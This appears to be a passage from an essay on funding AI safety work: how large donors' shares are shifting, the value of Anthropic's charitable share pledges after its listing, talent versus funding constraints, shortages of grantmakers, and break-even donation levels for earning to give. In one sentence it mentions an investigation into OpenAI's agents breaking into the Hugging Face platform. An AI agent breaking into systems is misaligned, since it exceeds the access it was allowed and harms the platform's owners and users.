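The ratio has probably shifted since. Good Ventures' marginal AI grant is likely to be worse now that it spends so much more, which raises the ratio without making any outside grant better. But other donors have grown too, so a group that wants a second or third donor should find one more easily. Figures for 11 funders, some of them rough estimates, imply that Coefficient Giving's share of their AI safety giving will fall from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to just over half of about $1.8 billion in 2026.

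The offer of a personal portfolio of grants was for people giving at least $250,000 a year. Smaller donors do not get that advice, so the ratio may not apply to them, but some of the reasons behind it still do. A German who gives €500 to a German policy group makes it a little less dependent on American money, and the donation counts towards the half that must come from elsewhere. Finding the right group is difficult, though, and twenty hours of research is reasonable for a donation of $1 million but not for one of €500. Most small donors would therefore do better to rely on a specialist fund or on someone they trust who knows the field.

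### Whether a dollar now beats a dollar later

One forum commenter argued that the timing of an outside donation should not matter. If a marginal dollar from Open Philanthropy did more good in 2025 than in 2029, Open Philanthropy should have moved money from 2029 to 2025 until a marginal dollar did equal good in both years.

Another commenter answered that Open Philanthropy did not have enough staff to spend more in 2025, especially on technical work. This left useful grants unfunded, though it might cover them once it had hired more people. Someone replied that hiring is a spending decision too. On this view, a funder should hire until another salary does no more good than another grant, so anyone who expects the value of Open Philanthropy's grants to fall over time must think it is making a mistake.

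Open Philanthropy later admitted to spending too slowly, but a bigger salary budget does not quickly produce experienced grantmakers. The argument also applies only to grants a funder is willing to make. Good Ventures cannot donate to political campaigns, so it cannot equalise the value of those donations across years.

Coefficient Giving used to spend slowly, which gave other donors a reason to give early. That reason is weaker now that Coefficient Giving is spending much faster. The stronger reason is that many new donors may soon start giving.

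### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had sold them at $83 each, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. They closed at $97.17 on the first day and at $87.64 two trading days later. Canelakes describes several large commitments to charity, all of them in shares. At $87.64, they would be worth roughly the following:

| Source of the money | Value | When it can move | How firm it is |
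|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable announced | Anthropic has transferred the shares to a company it owns |
| Employees' pledged shares | $21 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | Pledged through a company programme |
| Anthropic's match for employees | $49 billion | Depends on employees' gifts | Set out in the plan documents |
| The seven founders' pledges | $118 billion | Some from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Revocable and not legally binding |

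About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its matching programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer staff. An early employee who gives $1 million in shares can therefore send $4 million to charity. The founders have pledged 80% of their holdings, but Anthropic describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

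No one knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The gifts Anthropic has announced include $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area, $150 million for fellowships at nonprofits and $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs. But if employees spent even 1% of their pledged and matched shares on AI safety each year, the field would gain about $700 million annually.

### Giving before the money arrives

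The case for giving now is that later donations would do less good if funding grew. Adding $700 million a year to the current $1.8 billion would reduce the value of the next dollar by about 28%, assuming logarithmic returns. A donor who waited would then need an investment gain of 39% to do as much good. New opportunities would offset some of the fall, but only if organisations were ready to use the money, and a group that hires and trains people in early 2027 will be better prepared than one that waits. Todd made a similar case in 2024, when he predicted, at least partly correctly, that other donors would cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years.

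The new money could also arrive late. Many employees put their shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that have no minimum annual payout. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported before the listing that would-be buyers struggled to find employees willing to sell, because many thought the company was worth more than its valuation. Employees who still think so have a reason to keep their shares. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, said that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and that it does not happen automatically.

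This makes it risky for a group to expand on the strength of pledges. FTX's collapse is the obvious warning, although Transformer notes that a fall in Anthropic's value would not let anyone claw back donations of shares that employees had legitimately earned. Future gifts could still shrink quickly. The estimated value of the commitments, excluding the founders' pledges, fell by $12 billion between the first day of trading and the following Monday, more than ten times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety this year.

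Existing donors are exposed to the same risk. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit last year. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) points out that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for scrutinising AI companies just as the need for it grew. Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, depends on philanthropic grants.

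One person Chen consulted about the chance of an 80% crash in AI companies' value got an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. If such a crash happened and AI safety funding also fell by 80%, an extra dollar would do five times as much good, assuming logarithmic returns. With a 10% chance of this, the expected value of a dollar held in cash would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.4 times its value if no crash were possible.

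That is a reason to keep some money outside AI shares, but it conflicts with the case for giving now. A donor can most easily do both by funding a reserve that a group can draw on if its other income falls. The reserve would be most useful if something like high borrowing costs made shares crash while AI models kept improving.

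## Whether AI safety is short of money or of people, and what that means for earning to give

A donation to AI safety does little good if nobody suitable is available to do the work it would pay for. People who want to help can work on the problem directly or earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. The usual advice on which to choose depends on whether the field is talent-constrained or funding-constrained. An organisation is talent-constrained if it would gain more from extra suitable people than from the money it costs to employ them, and funding-constrained if it would gain more from the money.

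Whether AI safety is shorter of money or of people can be measured by how much in donations an organisation would give up to keep a particular employee. If an organisation would give up $1 million a year to keep a researcher who could donate only $100,000 a year from another job, the researcher should stay.

### What leaders answered

80,000 Hours put this question to leaders of effective altruism organisations, several of which worked on AI safety. It surveyed 38 people for *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and 37 for *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism in 2018?*. It asked the leaders to imagine that a typical recent hire could not work for them, or for anyone else, for three years, and to say how much money would make up for the loss.

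| Type of hire | Median, 2017 | Median, 2018 | 10th to 90th percentile, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $1 million | $3 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior | $250,000 | $450,000 | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

The 2018 medians work out at $1 million a year for a senior hire and $150,000 for a junior one. Leaders that year rated their organisations' talent constraints at 2.8 and their funding constraints at 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4.

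80,000 Hours advised readers to give the dollar figures little weight. Fewer than 30 people answered each of these questions, often quickly, and some had probably read the previous year's results. A group with more cash than it can use will also give up a lot of it to keep any staff member, even if the same money would do plenty of good elsewhere. 80,000 Hours concluded in 2019 that talking about "talent constraints" in general was misleading, and that naming the particular skills a problem needed was more useful.

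The biggest flaw in these estimates is that leaders were valuing people they had already found, trained and come to trust. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (80,000 Hours, 2018) used this to explain why the same organisations hired slowly. Finding and training the next person takes up senior staff time, and the person may not work out.

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked 25 attendees how much money would persuade them to hire their second-choice applicant instead of their first. The average answer was $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. To leave the post empty, they wanted an average of $272,222 if it was junior and $1.45 million if it was senior. These are one-off sums, a few high answers pull up the averages, and some respondents found the questions too difficult. The attendees wanted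 good people, but their organisations could also have used another $86 million in a year before an extra dollar did half as much good as it did at the time of the survey.

### Why money does not easily buy talent

The original case for earning to give assumed that money could always pay for someone else's work. If a software engineer can donate enough to employ two researchers, donating looks twice as good as becoming a researcher of the same ability.

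But the engineer may not be able to find two such researchers. People who can lead safety research are rare, and two average researchers cannot replace an excellent one if the problem is too hard for them. The best candidates might also want the $1 million a year they could make in finance, and at that salary $10 billion would pay for only 250 careers of 40 years. Others care so little about money that a higher salary would not persuade them. An employer should also be wary of researchers who come only for the pay, because research is hard to supervise and the employer has to trust them to drop a project that is no longer useful.

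Altruists who accept low pay are less of a bargain than they seem, because someone who takes $100,000 instead of $200,000 might otherwise have donated the difference. But most people will take a larger pay cut for work they care about than they would donate, so hiring them is usually still a good deal.

In its 2017 survey, 80,000 Hours asked leaders what they would do if they tried to spend more on attracting talent. One guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by only about 10% but total costs by about 30%, because existing staff would expect a raise too. Another said that the qualified people they needed "just don't really exist".

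Staff at Rethink Priorities, which does research on several causes, objected that they had hired many researchers and could have hired more with a bigger budget. A sceptic replied that it was too early to judge the new researchers' work, and that Rethink Priorities was hiring from a pool of candidates that others had built up. Money does buy some talent, but each extra person can cost far more than their salary.

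### The shortage of money in 2023

For years, AI safety grantmakers could generally fund the projects they found promising and still have money left over. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (Wentworth, 2023) reports that this had reversed by July 2023. FTX's collapse had removed a large funder while the number of researchers was still growing. Wentworth, relying mostly on word of mouth, did not expect the Long-Term Future Fund to be able to pay for every grant it wanted to make. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* cites one of the fund's managers, who in September 2023 expected a funding gap of $450,000 a month for the next six months.

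According to a comment on Wentworth's post, Open Philanthropy's staff said they had too few qualified grantmakers to hand out money fast enough. Meanwhile, the Long-Term Future Fund's total funding gap was only $2.7 million over the six months, so money was poorly distributed as well as scarce.

People choosing careers were slow to hear about the shortage. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* describes someone who spent about six months deciding between earning to give and alignment research. None of the several people they consulted mentioned that money was a major bottleneck. Such delays are a problem for any career advice based on the current shortage, because the shortage appeared within months and a career lasts decades.

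### Who is scarce in 2026

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviewed about three years of published material on hiring in the field and found that shortages differ by type of work.

| Kind of work | Who is scarce | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Senior researchers, research managers, probably security specialists | Fair, but much of it comes from MATS |
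| Policy | People with both technical and policy skills, experienced political operators | Poor; the fullest public source dates from 2023 |
| Operations and building the field | Senior managers, people who know the field well | Mostly interviews and anecdotes |
| Grantmaking | Grantmakers in general | Mostly from Coefficient Giving's own staff |
| Leading and founding organisations | Probably leaders; unclear for founders | Anecdotes only |

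Junior researchers are not on the list. Zurek expects research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, even though many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Operations jobs also often attract hundreds of applicants, but employers find almost none suitable. Experienced business managers tend to know little about AI safety, and people who know the field well tend to be junior. An unfilled senior post can prevent many other hires, because a group without a good head of operations may be unable to take on more researchers.

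Many policy jobs also require living in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree.

Zurek had worked in AI safety for only four months, and warned that much of the evidence came from a few organisations that publish a lot. The review shows what employers complain about more reliably than it shows how many people the field lacks.

### Why there are too many juniors and too few seniors

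Suppose a research group has one senior researcher, who already supervises four juniors and has no time for more. Each junior's work is worth $100,000 a year more than it costs. A fifth junior, however bright, would add almost nothing because nobody could guide them. A second senior researcher would let the group take on four more juniors, adding $400,000 a year on top of the value of the senior researcher's own work. The group therefore badly needs senior researchers even though it has to turn good juniors away.

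More money would not solve this quickly, because experience takes years to build. Founders are also valuable, because each new organisation creates jobs for other people. In the discussion of 80,000 Hours' 2018 explanation, one reader warned that vague talk of a talent shortage could lead a young management consultant to give up a promising career and spend years applying for jobs without success.

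Coefficient Giving's 2026 search for grantmakers shows how confusing talk of a shortage of people is for applicants. In May, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the organization had extended the deadline because too few people had applied. A rejected applicant later quoted an email reporting more than 1,500 applications and called the bottleneck imaginary.

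Readers asked why Coefficient Giving didn't hire slightly weaker candidates, or more managers, if the alternative was to leave millions of dollars unspent. Muehlhauser argued that hiring people below the bar would use up managers' time, which was also scarce. But he also said that it had hired several successful grantmakers straight from university or around graduate school, so long experience can't be essential. The readers' objection is strong, because a weaker grantmaker is still worth hiring if the grants they add do enough good to justify the time spent managing them.

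### How much another grantmaker adds

The best evidence that more grantmakers would help comes from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) reported that the team had tripled in size in a year. Its grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and the team thought impact per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the new grantmakers found more of the best grants, rather than only funding weaker proposals.

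That result is less certain than the spending figures. Mendel was recruiting for the team, the team was judging its own grants, and most of the grants were too recent to have produced much. Better AI models were also making new research possible, which would have improved the pool of grants anyway.

Mendel's account and Favaloro's earlier surprise at how few excellent technical grants were ready to fund can both be right if grantmakers help to create the good grants. Mendel spent most of his time trying to get better proposals, by describing the research he wanted or pitching ideas to researchers. In one case, Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 for computing power. Mendel encouraged him to be more ambitious, and eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They later founded Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove that software works as intended.

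One reader of Muehlhauser's post argued that the case for more grantmakers depends on whether they can create good projects. If money is plentiful and strong applicants are few, a grantmaker who can't do this has little to do, and the reader had seen no evidence that most could. Another reader estimated that the field had about 1,400 workers and 50 grantmakers, and said that 28 workers per grantmaker didn't sound like a heavy load. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the relevant number was how many people could be working on AI safety if someone funded them.

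If Hazell is right that only 30 to 60 people make AI safety grants, this year's $1.8 billion comes to between $30 million and $60 million per grantmaker. He made that rough estimate in 20 minutes. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says the field needs dozens more grantmakers, but also that even entry-level jobs are hard to get. 80,000 Hours is not an independent source, because Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

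In September 2026, Coefficient Giving still described staff time as the main limit on increasing its impact. It also reported that there were "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". So even with enough grantmakers, the field would be short of people to carry out the projects.

The last dollar gives a way to estimate the value of another grantmaker. Muehlhauser expects a new hire to move over $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually sit in an account for another year. The hire adds only the difference between what the money achieves now and what it would have achieved later. If it does 10% more good now, the hire is worth $3 million in donations at the level of the last dollar. If it does 1% more, the hire is worth $300,000, and if the hire can find only grants no better than the last dollar, the hire adds nothing.

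### A break-even for earning to give

Suppose an AI safety group would pay $500,000 a year to have a particular person instead of the next-best candidate. Both would get the same salary, so it cancels out. To do more good by earning to give, that person would have to donate more than $500,000 a year to grants at the funding bar. If their donations do 2 to 5 times as much good per dollar as grants at the bar, as Open Philanthropy said of the grants it recommended to outside donors, they would break even at $100,000 to $250,000 a year.

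The $500,000 figure is invented, and it is high for most jobs. If hires stay for three years, the average answers to Rethink Priorities' survey come to about $150,000 a year for a senior post and $30,000 a year for a junior one.

| Advantage over the next-best candidate | Break-even donation at the bar | If donations do twice as much good | If they do five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | $500,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 |
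| Average senior post, 2024 survey | $150,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |
| Average junior post, 2024 survey | $30,000 | $15,000 | $6,000 |
| Invented example, but the post would stay empty | $1.6 million | $800,000 | $320,000 |

Personal fit matters most in choosing between earning to give and working in AI safety. A junior applicant who is only as good as an employer's average first choice could do more good by donating $30,000 a year than by taking the job, and many software engineers can afford to give that much. Very few people could donate enough to make up for turning down a job at which they would be exceptional.

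Replaceability can matter almost as much. In the 2024 survey, leaving a senior post empty cost about 3.2 times as much as hiring the second choice, which is where the $1.6 million comes from. That figure applies to a grantmaking job if, as Mendel says, turning down an offer usually means one fewer hire. If the runner-up would do $200,000 worth of good a year at another safety group, taking the job means they go there, which raises the break-even at the bar from $500,000 to $700,000.

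The break-even donation also depends on how much money is in the field. If Anthropic's new donors lowered the value of a marginal dollar by the 28% estimated earlier, someone donating at the bar would have to give about $690,000 instead of $500,000. A donor who can find grants that large funders won't make is less affected. If those grants are twice as good as the current bar and stay that good when the bar halves, a donation of $250,000 still breaks even. This no longer holds if the new donors fund the same grants.

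A fall in funding makes donations more valuable relative to direct work. In 2021, when money was plentiful, Todd wrote that a donor would typically have to give over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million, to be worth as much as a good person in a role such as research leader or grantmaker. After FTX collapsed, readers pointed out that this exchange rate had assumed a surplus of money that no longer existed. Since the value of the last dollar may fall for several years and then rise again, someone who earns to give can save part of the money for a shortage, which someone doing direct work can't do with their labour.

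All these figures apply to someone who already has a job offer. Someone without one should account for the chance of rejection, but can usually apply while staying in a paid job, which takes a few days' work. Quitting to search full-time also means giving up a year's donations, and most junior applicants' odds of getting an offer are too poor to justify that.
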